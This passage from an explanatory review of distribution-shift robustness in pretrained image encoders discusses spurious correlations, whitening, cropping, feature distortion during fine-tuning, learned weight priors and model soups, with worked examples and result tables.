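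When the data and architecture are fixed, detection doesn't always improve with accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Some had contrastive pretraining followed by a supervised classifier, and others used adversarial training, stronger image alterations or longer schedules. Among networks no more accurate than the standard one (76.2%), detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these networks had gone through adversarial training, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

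Above 76.2% the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues found that some methods for raising accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the representation and make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Performance fell most for detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence and was more stable for those that use distances or other statistics of the features. A self-supervised encoder's advantage over a supervised one may therefore depend on which detector researchers choose and how they trained the supervised network.

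## New conditions versus misleading correlations

A classifier trained on the pet photographs may mistake a cat on a lawn for a dog, even though its training set contained some cats on lawns. It may also fail on photographs taken at night, because it learned only from daytime ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining can help with the night photographs but not with the cat on the lawn.

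They call a shift in-support if every input the model receives in use could reasonably have come from the training distribution. If most of the cats are indoors in training and outdoors after deployment, only the proportions have changed. A shift is out-of-support if it brings inputs that the training distribution could not reasonably have produced, such as the night photographs. "Training distribution" here means the labelled task data, so night photographs are out of support even if the encoder processed millions of them during pretraining. Pretraining could help with them because of that earlier exposure.

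### The part of the weights that training leaves alone

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, which scores an input *x* by the weighted sum *w*·*x* and predicts a class from the sign of the score. They assume the training inputs lie in a subspace, so there is at least one direction in which the inputs never vary. They also assume the logistic loss has a minimum. It has none if a weighted sum can separate the classes perfectly, because scaling up those weights always reduces the loss.

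With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent ends at

w = w_ref + (the part of w_init orthogonal to the subspace),

where w_init is the starting point and w_ref depends only on the labelled data. Each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input, so every step stays inside the subspace, and the part of the weights outside it keeps its initial value. Inside the subspace the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any start.

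Suppose daytime photographs vary only along the first of two axes, and the second axis measures a cue visible only at night. Let w_ref be (1.5, 0).

| | Pretrained start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | (0.3, 2) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Final weights | (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 0.1) |
| Score on a daytime photograph, (−1, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Score on a night photograph, (−0.5, 1) | 1.25 | −0.65 |

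The two classifiers agree on every daytime photograph but give opposite answers for the night one. The pretrained weight of 2 helps only if the cue points the same way in the new task, and it can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, the network was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not.

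The formula also applies to misleading correlations. Let the first number be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. Suppose the two always agree in training, so the data lie on the diagonal, and 10% of the labels are wrong, so that the loss has a minimum. Then w_ref is about (1.1, 1.1). A classifier that starts from zero ends at w_ref and gives an outdoor cat, (1, −1), a score of 0. A classifier that starts from (2, 0), which puts weight only on the animal, ends at about (2.1, 0.1) and gives the outdoor cat a score of 2.

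Once the training set includes outdoor cats and indoor dogs, however, the data cover both directions and every starting point leads to the same weights. A correlation without exceptions therefore behaves like an out-of-support shift, which pretraining can help with. This fits the result Yuge Shi and colleagues got with coloured shapes, where joint embedding lost its advantage over supervised training when the correlation had enough exceptions.

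Real training differs from the theorem's setting in several ways. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, including those the data never affect, so with long enough training it would erase the pretrained weight of 2. If the classes are perfectly separable, the weights inside the subspace keep growing while the weight of 2 stays fixed, so its influence shrinks. More importantly, the theorem covers only changes to the starting weights of a linear classifier with fixed inputs, whereas pretraining a network changes the features.

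Better features can matter even for familiar photographs. In the generative classifier's example of a cat on a lawn, the animal's appearance outweighed the background because it was the more reliable clue. If an encoder's animal feature were right only 80% of the time and the background 90%, a well-fitted probe would give the background more weight and misclassify the cat. An encoder with a more reliable animal feature can correct that error, even though the labels are still just as correlated with the background.

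### Tests on fine-tuned networks

To test whether the rule holds for deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pretrained and then fine-tuned on it. The largest pretrained network had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2.

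They then built four shifts by altering ImageNet photographs, so that they knew which shifts were in-support.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have their class's own tint, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes are four times as common as the others | The proportions are reversed | In-support |
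| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Fine-tuned vision transformers had close to zero effective robustness on the two in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the other two. Changing the strength of the bias made little difference, except that pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training images had their class's own tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, as in the example with the diagonal.

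Natural shifts mix the two types. To separate them, the team trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet photographs from those in a shifted set. They counted an image as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted set, and in-support otherwise. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained networks were much more robust on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement, but the difference remained large after the team reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images.

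The in-support groups were small, with only 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions. Pretraining also doesn't always help with out-of-support examples. The classifier put 8,080 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 photographs in the out-of-support group, yet pretraining barely helped with them. They look much like ImageNet photographs, so they may have been difficult for reasons other than an inability to extrapolate.

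These results don't isolate the effect of self-supervision. The four artificial tests used CLIP and AugReg, which is a vision transformer pretrained with labels. The broader collection also included supervised and CLIP models. A self-supervised encoder pretrained only on the task's own daytime photographs would have had no night images to learn from. This may partly explain why Fang and colleagues found so little effective robustness in encoders pretrained on ImageNet alone.

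### Pretraining combined with better labels

If pretraining doesn't correct a misleading correlation, engineers can try to correct it in the labelled data. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which keeps a trained network and refits only its last layer. The refit uses data that give every group equal weight, so outdoor cats count as much as indoor ones. This requires someone to label the groups.

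Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested pretraining and last-layer retraining on FMoW, where the test images come from later years and include regions that are rare in the training data. Each method gave a ResNet-50 some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, which is good evidence that they repair different failures.

For CelebA, they changed the training data instead. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender helps predict hair colour. They chose photographs of 32 women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. The resulting 64 images include no men, and neither age nor hairstyle predicts hair colour in them.

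Fine-tuning CLIP on the 64 images gave it both high accuracy and high effective robustness, whereas fine-tuning it on all of CelebA gave it very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on edited images also became more robust, but they needed many more images for similar accuracy and generalised less well from women to men. The edited images removed the misleading correlation, while pretraining made it possible to learn from so few images and to extend the rule to men.

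CLIP had an advantage here over a purely visual encoder. The team initialised CLIP's classifier from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could do the task to some extent before it received any labelled photographs.

### Spurious correlations in the encoder

So far, the misleading correlation has been in the labelled data, but the unlabelled images can contain it too. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, tested whether self-supervised encoders learn it. They trained SimSiam from scratch on each of five datasets with such a correlation. They then fitted a linear probe on a balanced sample, where the misleading feature no longer predicted the label, so using it would not improve the probe's predictions. The last column shows results for encoders trained with labels on the same datasets.

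| Task (misleading feature) | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | Supervised, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: hair colour (gender) | 81.9% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Coloured digits: digit group (colour) | 82.1% | 80.7% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift: cat or dog (indoors or outdoors) | 55.8% | 42.3% | 83.5% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10: object (colour of added lines) | 75.1% | 43.4% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds: type of bird (land or water) | 50.7% | 48.3% | 41.1% |

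Spurious CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence, because SimSiam did reasonably well on average but badly on the worst group. MetaShift and Waterbirds are harder to interpret. Both have two classes, so average accuracies of 55.8% and 50.7% are close to chance, and the encoders seem to have learned little about the animals in any group. Small training sets could explain this even if the spurious correlations had no effect.

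Hamidieh and colleagues left colour distortion out of their image alterations. Including it might have made the encoder ignore the colours of the digits and lines, so the results don't show how SimSiam's standard recipe would do on those two datasets.

### Why balancing the groups may not help

With labelled training, a common remedy for misleading correlations is to balance the groups. Hamidieh and colleagues balanced the images used for self-supervised pretraining, with mixed results. When they cut every group to the size of the smallest, worst-group accuracy fell from 43.4% to 29.0% on Spurious CIFAR-10 and from 80.7% to 70.1% on the coloured digits. When they repeated images from the smaller groups, it fell to 24.1% on Spurious CIFAR-10 and 75.4% on the digits. On CelebA, repeating images raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 81.6%.

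Their explanation is that ordinary image alterations hide the useful feature more often than the misleading one. To measure this, they trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of groups and tested them on altered images. On Waterbirds, the classifiers confused different types of bird on the same background 25.3% of the time, but the same type of bird on different backgrounds only 11.2% of the time. The pattern held on the three other datasets they measured, though the difference on MetaShift was small (16.3% against 13.6%).

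The kernel analysis of contrastive learning shows why balancing can't remove this preference. If we treat the two Waterbirds error rates as rough probabilities that the bird or the background differs between views, the eigenvalue is about 1 − 2 × 0.253 = 0.49 for the bird and 1 − 2 × 0.112 = 0.78 for the background. In the example with circles and squares, all four combinations of shape and colour were equally common, but the encoder still preferred whichever feature changed less between views. Hamidieh and colleagues prove a similar result for four groups of equal size.

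They also conclude that a probe on such an encoder will rely on the background, but this can only be true if the background predicts the labels in the probe's training data. In their experiments it did not, so the failures must come from an encoder that lost the useful feature or represented it poorly. Some of the damage from balancing probably has a simpler cause, since shrinking groups leaves fewer images and repeating images adds no variety.

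Hamidieh and colleagues instead changed the network. One view passes through the ordinary encoder and the other through a copy with the smallest weights removed from its last layers, and training makes the two outputs agree. They hoped this would push the last layers towards harder features. Averaged over the five best settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.3% to 60.3% on MetaShift and from 43.4% to 54.6% on Spurious CIFAR-10, but fell from 80.7% to 77.2% on the coloured digits. The paper's headline worst-group result for MetaShift is higher, at 79.6%, but the paper gives an average accuracy of only 70.1% for the same method, and a model's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its average accuracy.

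### Images that an encoder learns slowly

Balancing groups requires group labels, which unlabelled collections usually lack. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, found a substitute. During pretraining, the representations of two views become similar sooner for images that follow a spurious correlation than for images that break it. They therefore keep a running average *s* of each image's similarity between views and sample the image in proportion to

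max( 0, *s*\* − γ(*s* − *s*\*) ),

where *s*\* is a threshold and γ controls how strongly the method favours slow images. If *s*\* is 0.6 and γ is 2, an image with a similarity of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2, so the slower image appears four times as often.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruptions. In the training set, most images of each class had that class's own type of corruption, and the rest had a random type. In the test set, every image had a random type. The table shows accuracy when 95% or 99.5% of the training images had their class's own type.

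| Method | 95%, ordinary sampling | 95%, speed-aware | 99.5%, ordinary sampling | 99.5%, speed-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 51.5% | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| DINO | 52.8% | 54.7% | 30.3% | 32.9% |

The new sampling improved every method by only one to four points. It also left most of the problem unsolved on CelebA, where the share of blond men that a SimCLR probe identified rose from 37.2% to 38.9%.

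Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on the same biased images as the encoders. The low accuracies therefore reflect both a weakness in the encoder and the probe's own reliance on the misleading feature, which Yuge Shi and colleagues call head bias. SimSiam's low scores may also come from an encoder that is weak even without the correlation, but there is no result for that case.

When the correlation was stronger, the representation's variance was concentrated in fewer directions. Zhu and colleagues point out that a probe trained by gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and they expect the misleading feature to lie in those directions.

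### Whitening the representation

If large variance is the problem, engineers can remove it without retraining the encoder. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies whitening, which shifts and rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Whitening requires no labels and no knowledge of which feature is misleading.

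They express the usual penalty on a probe's weights as

Σₖ *v*ₖ² / λₖ,

where λₖ is the variance along the *k*-th main direction and *v*ₖ is the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. If the room has a variance of 4 and the animal 0.25, relying on the animal costs 16 times as much as relying equally on the room. Whitening makes the costs equal. A probe trained without a penalty has the same preference when the classes are separable, because gradient descent then approaches the separating rule with the smallest weights.

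In a simulation, Holstege and colleagues combined a core feature, a misleading feature five times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. Without whitening, the probe used the misleading feature for most examples and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions. For a whitened probe with more noise features than examples, their theorem gives a weight of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the misleading one. The misleading feature has a typical size of 5, so it contributes only about 0.02 to the score.

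On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the task. Rescaling each coordinate separately, without removing the correlations between them, lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are misleading, it made no significant difference to a probe on BERT. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not lie along a high-variance direction, and that the task may partly depend on them.

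Whitening, like LeJEPA's equal variances, removes the preference for stable features that image alterations build into a representation. In the example with varying colour, that preference made a penalised probe rely more on shape, so whitening would have made the probe less robust.

### Last-layer retraining and cropping

When the misleading feature is the background, an engineer can also remove most of it from the image. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) uses the attention map of a small self-supervised vision transformer to find the main object. It takes two crops where the attention is strongest, passes each through a frozen encoder, and trains a probe on the combined vectors. The method requires no group labels.

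The table compares worst-group accuracy for the small (21 million parameters) and giant (1.1 billion) frozen DINOv2 encoders. Spawrious contains images of dogs, with backgrounds that are correlated with breed in the training data. Its "many-to-many" version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds.

| Encoder and method | Waterbirds | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | MetaShift, cat or dog |
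|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary probe | 72.7% | 71.7% | 25.0% | 56.0% |
| Small, last-layer retraining | 90.4% | 74.9% | 49.9% | 54.5% |
| Small, crops | 80.4% | 80.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Small, crops and last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 88.8% | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| Giant, ordinary probe | 92.8% | 77.7% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Giant, last-layer retraining | 96.4% | 89.9% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Giant, crops chosen by the small encoder | 95.3% | 79.9% | 64.6% | 76.6% |

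For the small encoder, cropping beat last-layer retraining on three of these four tests, although it used less information. Combining the two methods worked best on the first three tests. On the cats and dogs, last-layer retraining slightly reduced accuracy for both encoders, so balanced training data doesn't reliably help with every change of background.

The attention maps give some support to the view that training objectives matter. Rammohan and colleagues compared DINO with DeiT, a supervised vision transformer of the same size, also trained on ImageNet. DINO's attention fell on the main object much more reliably. Larger encoders were worse at this. On Waterbirds, 76.7% of a small DINOv3 model's final attention fell inside the box around the bird, compared with 57.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The team therefore used a small encoder to choose the crops and a large one to represent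 them.

Cropping fails when the main object alone isn't enough for classification. On a new test with eight kinds of animal in places that never appeared in training, it reduced the giant encoder's worst-class accuracy from 75.9% to 70.8%. Cropping also can't separate hair colour from gender, since both are visible in the same part of a portrait.

### Is the feature missing or unused?

Broadly pretrained encoders often capture the useful feature even when the classifier trained on top of them doesn't use it. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer reduced the small DINOv2 encoder's worst-group error from 27.3% to 9.6%. The encoder didn't change, so about two-thirds of the original errors occurred because the first version of that layer didn't use the available information about the bird.

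The many-to-many version of Spawrious is harder. Even with balanced data, a linear probe on the small encoder classified only 49.9% of the worst group correctly. Giving the same encoder crops instead of whole images raised this to 64.6%. The encoder could therefore recognise features of the dog that a linear probe couldn't extract from its representation of the whole image. A user with a frozen encoder and a linear probe effectively can't use such features without changing the image.

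Encoders pretrained on a small, biased collection are more likely to lack the feature. Hamidieh and colleagues trained probes on SimSiam with balanced labels, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still only 48.3%. A similar probe on a SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 79.3%. On the cats and dogs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 42.3% to 69.5%. The ImageNet encoder was larger and trained on more images, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the data. But both encoders were trained with SimSiam's loss, so the loss was probably not the main obstacle.

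An encoder pretrained on ImageNet with labels did even better on these two tests, at 84.3% and 83.1%. On CelebA, SimSiam did better, at 84.4% compared with 79.4% for the supervised encoder. Neither kind of training consistently preserved more of the information needed to classify the worst groups.

The results also qualify the rule that pretraining can't help with misleading correlations. With an ordinary probe on the biased Waterbirds labels, moving from the small DINOv2 encoder to the giant one raised worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 92.8%. Average accuracy also rose, from 88.7% to 97.8%, so the gain may not be effective robustness as Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured it. The larger encoder may have represented the birds so clearly that they predicted the labels better than the backgrounds did, which would explain the improvement.

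## Whether the pretrained prior survives training on a task

Most of the encoders in the previous section stayed frozen while a probe learned the task. Engineers often fine-tune the encoder too, because this usually raises accuracy on ordinary test data. But if the prior exists only in the starting weights, the task's loss does not protect it, and fine-tuning may overwrite features that the model needs when the data distribution shifts.

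### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) traces the damage to the new head, which usually starts with random or zero weights. The head makes large errors at first, and gradient descent reduces them by changing the encoder as well as the head. The encoder changes mostly affect the features of inputs that resemble the training examples. The head learns to fit these changed features, so it does not match the features of shifted inputs, which have changed less.

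Kumar and colleagues analyse this in a two-layer linear network, which predicts *v*·(*Bx*) for an input *x*. The matrix *B* is the encoder and the vector *v* is the head. For a squared error on one example, the gradient for the encoder is

2 ( *v*·*Bx* − *y* ) *v* *x*ᵀ.

If an input *u* is perpendicular to every training example *x*, then *x*ᵀ*u* = 0 and training never changes its representation *Bu*. The same fact preserved the pretrained prior in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem on logistic regression, but here the preserved features pass through a head that has adapted to different features.

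For example, suppose each input has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the correct answer is 0.8*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, and the pretrained encoder computes the single feature 0.6*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂. The head only has to multiply this feature by 4/3 to get the correct answer for every input. But *x*₂ is zero in every training example.

| Method | Final feature | Final head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.6*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ | 1.33 | 0.8*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ |
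| Fine-tuning from a head of zero | *x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ | 0.8 | 0.8*x*₁ + 0.48*x*₂ |

Fine-tuning with very small steps keeps the square of the head minus the square of the encoder's first weight constant, here at 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Fitting the training data also requires the head times this weight to be 0.8, so the only possible positive values are 0.8 for the head and 1 for the weight. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) the fine-tuned network predicts 0.48 instead of 0.8.

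The general theorem gives a lower bound on the fine-tuned network's error on shifted data. The bound is positive if the pretrained features are good enough, the shifted data include directions missing from the training data, and the head starts far enough from the ideal one. To be accurate in the missing directions, the head would have to move close to the ideal head. But the head and the encoder change together, so moving the head that far would also change the features of the training inputs and cause errors on those inputs. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

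As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the example, the head would start at 4/3, the error would already be zero, and fine-tuning would change nothing. Their proof that this works covers only perfect pretrained features, for which the probe alone would have been enough. Whether it helps when the features are imperfect is an empirical question.

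### What happened on ten distribution shifts

They tested the three methods with encoders that included MoCo-v2 and CLIP. The table gives the averages and four of the individual shifts.

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted data, average of ten test sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
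| DomainNet: from sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living-17: new varieties of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| FMoW: from North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10.1: a close repeat of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning was 2 points better than probing on ordinary data and 7 points worse on shifted data. Most of the 7 points come from three test sets: DomainNet, ImageNet-R (52.4% for fine-tuning, 70.6% for probing) and ImageNet-A (27.8% for fine-tuning, 45.7% for probing). On DomainNet, probing was also better on ordinary data, perhaps because the training set was small. The networks tested on ImageNet-R started from CLIP, whose pretraining images probably included many renditions. Fine-tuning may therefore have damaged a prior that came from the pretraining data.

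But fine-tuning beats probing when the shift is small, as it did on CIFAR-10.1 and, by 1.8 points, on ImageNet-V2. It also does better when the pretrained features are poor. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with MoCo-v1, an older encoder that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted data and probing reached 66%.

They also tested the mechanism by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the features of Living-17 images. The average distance was 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The linear theory predicts that features of shifted inputs move less, and that some don't move at all, but the measured difference was small. Probing first reduced both distances by a factor of about 17 or more. To test early stopping, they chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted test data, which is impossible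 in practice. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

### When the task needs a new feature

A task may need a feature that pretraining didn't supply, so training shouldn't aim only to preserve existing features. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows for a two-layer linear model that the longer engineers train the head first, the less the features change afterwards. The length of this probing stage therefore controls how much of the prior the network keeps. Too little change in the features can leave the classes overlapping.

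*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has learned all but one of the features a task needs. Fitting a probe before the network learns the missing feature makes the old features' output weights compensate for its absence. Those weights are wrong once the network learns the feature, so probing followed by fine-tuning doesn't reach zero test error in this setting.

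Boursier and Flammarion analyse a network whose head learns so much faster than its encoder that the head is always the best one for the current features. If the spare neuron starts with very small weights, its direction changes much faster than those of the pretrained neurons, so it can learn the new feature before they move noticeably. The number of labelled examples this requires grows with the size of the input but not with the number of features already learned.

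The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and perpendicular features, and it concerns error on ordinary data. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on Living-17, probing first worked better than giving the head a higher learning rate than the rest of the network. Real networks may need a much larger difference between the two rates, or the theory may omit something important about them.

### Putting the prior in the loss

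Another way to protect the prior is to make it part of the task's loss, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did with their Gaussian distribution over pretrained weights. For *n* labelled examples, the loss is

L(*w*, *V*) = −(1/*n*) [ Σᵢ log p(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *w*, *V*) + log N(*w* | μ, λΣ) + log N(*V* | 0, τ*I*) ].

Here *w* stands for the encoder's weights and *V* for the head's, and N is the Gaussian density with the given centre and covariance. The head is new, so its prior is a plain bell curve around zero with variance τ. Apart from a constant, the encoder's prior adds

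(1 / 2*n*λ) (*w* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*w* − μ)

to the loss. This penalty pulls the encoder back towards its pretrained weights throughout training, and it matters less as the number of labelled examples grows.

The centre μ is the average of the weights that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues recorded during the extra pretraining. The covariance is

Σ = ½ ( Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank ),

where the diagonal part contains the variance of each weight and the low-rank part describes how weights vary together. A full covariance matrix for a network with millions of weights would have trillions of entries, so the low-rank part uses only a few recorded deviations from the average.

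The covariance contains information that a starting point can't. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because raising both hardly affects the pretraining loss. With λ = 1 and before dividing by *n*, the penalty is 0.53 for raising both by 1 and 10 for raising one and lowering the other by 1. A diagonal covariance would give both changes a penalty of 1, and a starting point alone would penalize neither.

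The pretrained prior's covariance helps only if weight changes that barely raise the pretraining loss also barely raise the loss on the new task. To check this, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues moved a SimCLR encoder's weights along the covariance's five main directions and along ten random directions. The test loss on CIFAR-10 rose much less along the main directions than along the random ones.

The factor λ widens the prior. As pretraining data accumulate, the Gaussian becomes narrower, since fewer weights remain plausible for the pretraining task. But the new task may need different weights, and a prior that is too narrow would prevent the encoder from adapting. If λ is extremely large, the penalty disappears and the pretrained weights serve only as a starting point. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues choose λ using held-out data from the new task, and found that setting it too low did more harm than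 setting it too high.

### Results with learned priors, and a re-test

The next table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR. The last column shows the accuracy of the averaged predictions of 10 networks, whose weights were sampled according to their probability given the prior and the labels.

| Labelled images | Test set | Starting weights only | Learned prior | Learned prior, averaged |
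|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| 1,000 | CIFAR-10.1 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10.1 | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.3% |
| 50,000 | CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| 50,000 | CIFAR-10.1 | 89.7% | 90.2% | 91.2% |

The learned prior's gain in accuracy on the shifted test set, CIFAR-10.1, isn't evidence of effective robustness. With 1,000 labels, averaging with the prior raised accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-10.1. If the shift had reduced the averaged networks' odds of a correct answer by the same factor as the ordinary network's, they would have scored about 66% on CIFAR-10.1 instead of 57%. CIFAR-10.1 is also a very mild shift, and Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning did no worse than probing on it.

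Priors from self-supervised pretraining did better than those from supervised pretraining. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the averaged networks reached 78.4% with the self-supervised prior and 75.1% with the supervised one, although the two sets of starting weights alone gave nearly equal results (63.2% and 63.5%). Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested only the self-supervised prior on CIFAR-10.1, so their results don't show which kind is more robust.

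A later re-test casts doubt on how much the prior adds. *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024) started from the same SimCLR weights and tuned every method separately. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, ordinary fine-tuning reached 78% to 82%, about the same as the best result in the table above. Across five datasets with 5 to 300 examples per class, the learned priors gave little or no gain on two datasets, a gain of 1.5 to 3 points on two others, and a gain of more than 8 points on one.

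Harvey and colleagues also found that a prior with equal spread in all directions around the pretrained weights worked about as well as one with the low-rank covariance. This contradicts Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, who found the covariance important. One possible reason is an error in the original code, which multiplied the diagonal part by λ but the low-rank part by λ². With λ = 100, the low-rank part would be 100 times too large. The code also applied ordinary weight decay, which pulled the encoder's weights towards zero while the prior pulled them towards their pretrained values.

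The original figures for very small training sets are also hard to explain. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report 18.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ten labelled images, but ten images can cover at most 10 of the 100 classes, so even perfect recognition of those classes would give an accuracy of about 10%.

Harvey and colleagues studied single networks, so the re-test doesn't settle whether averaging over many networks helps. They also didn't measure accuracy under distribution shift. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights is still a reasonable way to preserve a prior, but neither team shows that it makes a network more robust than carefully tuned ordinary fine-tuning does.

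### Averaging several fine-tuned networks

Engineers can also limit the effect of fine-tuning by averaging weights. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes earlier work that averaged CLIP's original weights with its fine-tuned ones and achieved a good balance between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. A related method, called a model soup, fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained network with different settings and averages their weights. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single fine-tuned copy.

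In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) added a short round of self-supervised training between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one experiment, they gave four copies of a masked autoencoder this extra training on ImageNet, each with a different objective. They then fine-tuned each copy four times on ImageNet's labels and averaged all 16 networks. In a second experiment, the extra training used masked prediction on half of the corrupted test images, without labels. They again fine-tuned on clean images, then tested on the other half of the corrupted ones. LAION-C is a newer test set with different kinds of corruption.

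| Images for the extra pretraining | Networks averaged | ImageNet-C | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary soup | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Clean ImageNet | From one extra run | 31.4% | 21.5% |
| Clean ImageNet | From several extra runs | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-C | From one extra run | 35.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet-C | From several extra runs | 35.7% | 23.3% |
| LAION-C | From one extra run | 31.7% | 27.4% |
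| LAION-C | From several extra runs | 32.6% | 29.5% |

Without images from the test distribution, mixing the four objectives beat the better of the two alternatives by only 0.9 points on each test. It made almost no difference on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where the evenly averaged networks scored within 0.1 points of an ordinary soup.

With corrupted images, accuracy rose by a further 3.4 points on ImageNet-C and 6.6 on LAION-C. Averaging over several runs accounts for little of this, because a soup from one extra run already reached 35.1% and 27.4%. The gain was specific to the corruptions used in the extra pretraining. Training on ImageNet-C's corruptions improved accuracy on LAION-C by only 0.4 points, and training on LAION-C's corruptions improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.2. This supports the strict data view, in which a model withstands a shift because it has already processed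 images of that kind.

The experiment also shows that a prior can survive full fine-tuning. After the extra pretraining, each network trained for 10 passes on clean labelled images and still kept much of what it had learned about corrupted ones.

### Light and full fine-tuning

Light fine-tuning keeps most of the pretrained weights fixed. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds *PQ* to it, where *P* and *Q* are thin, trainable matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, *P* and *Q* with a rank of 8 have 12,288 weights in total, about 2% of the 589,824 in *W*.

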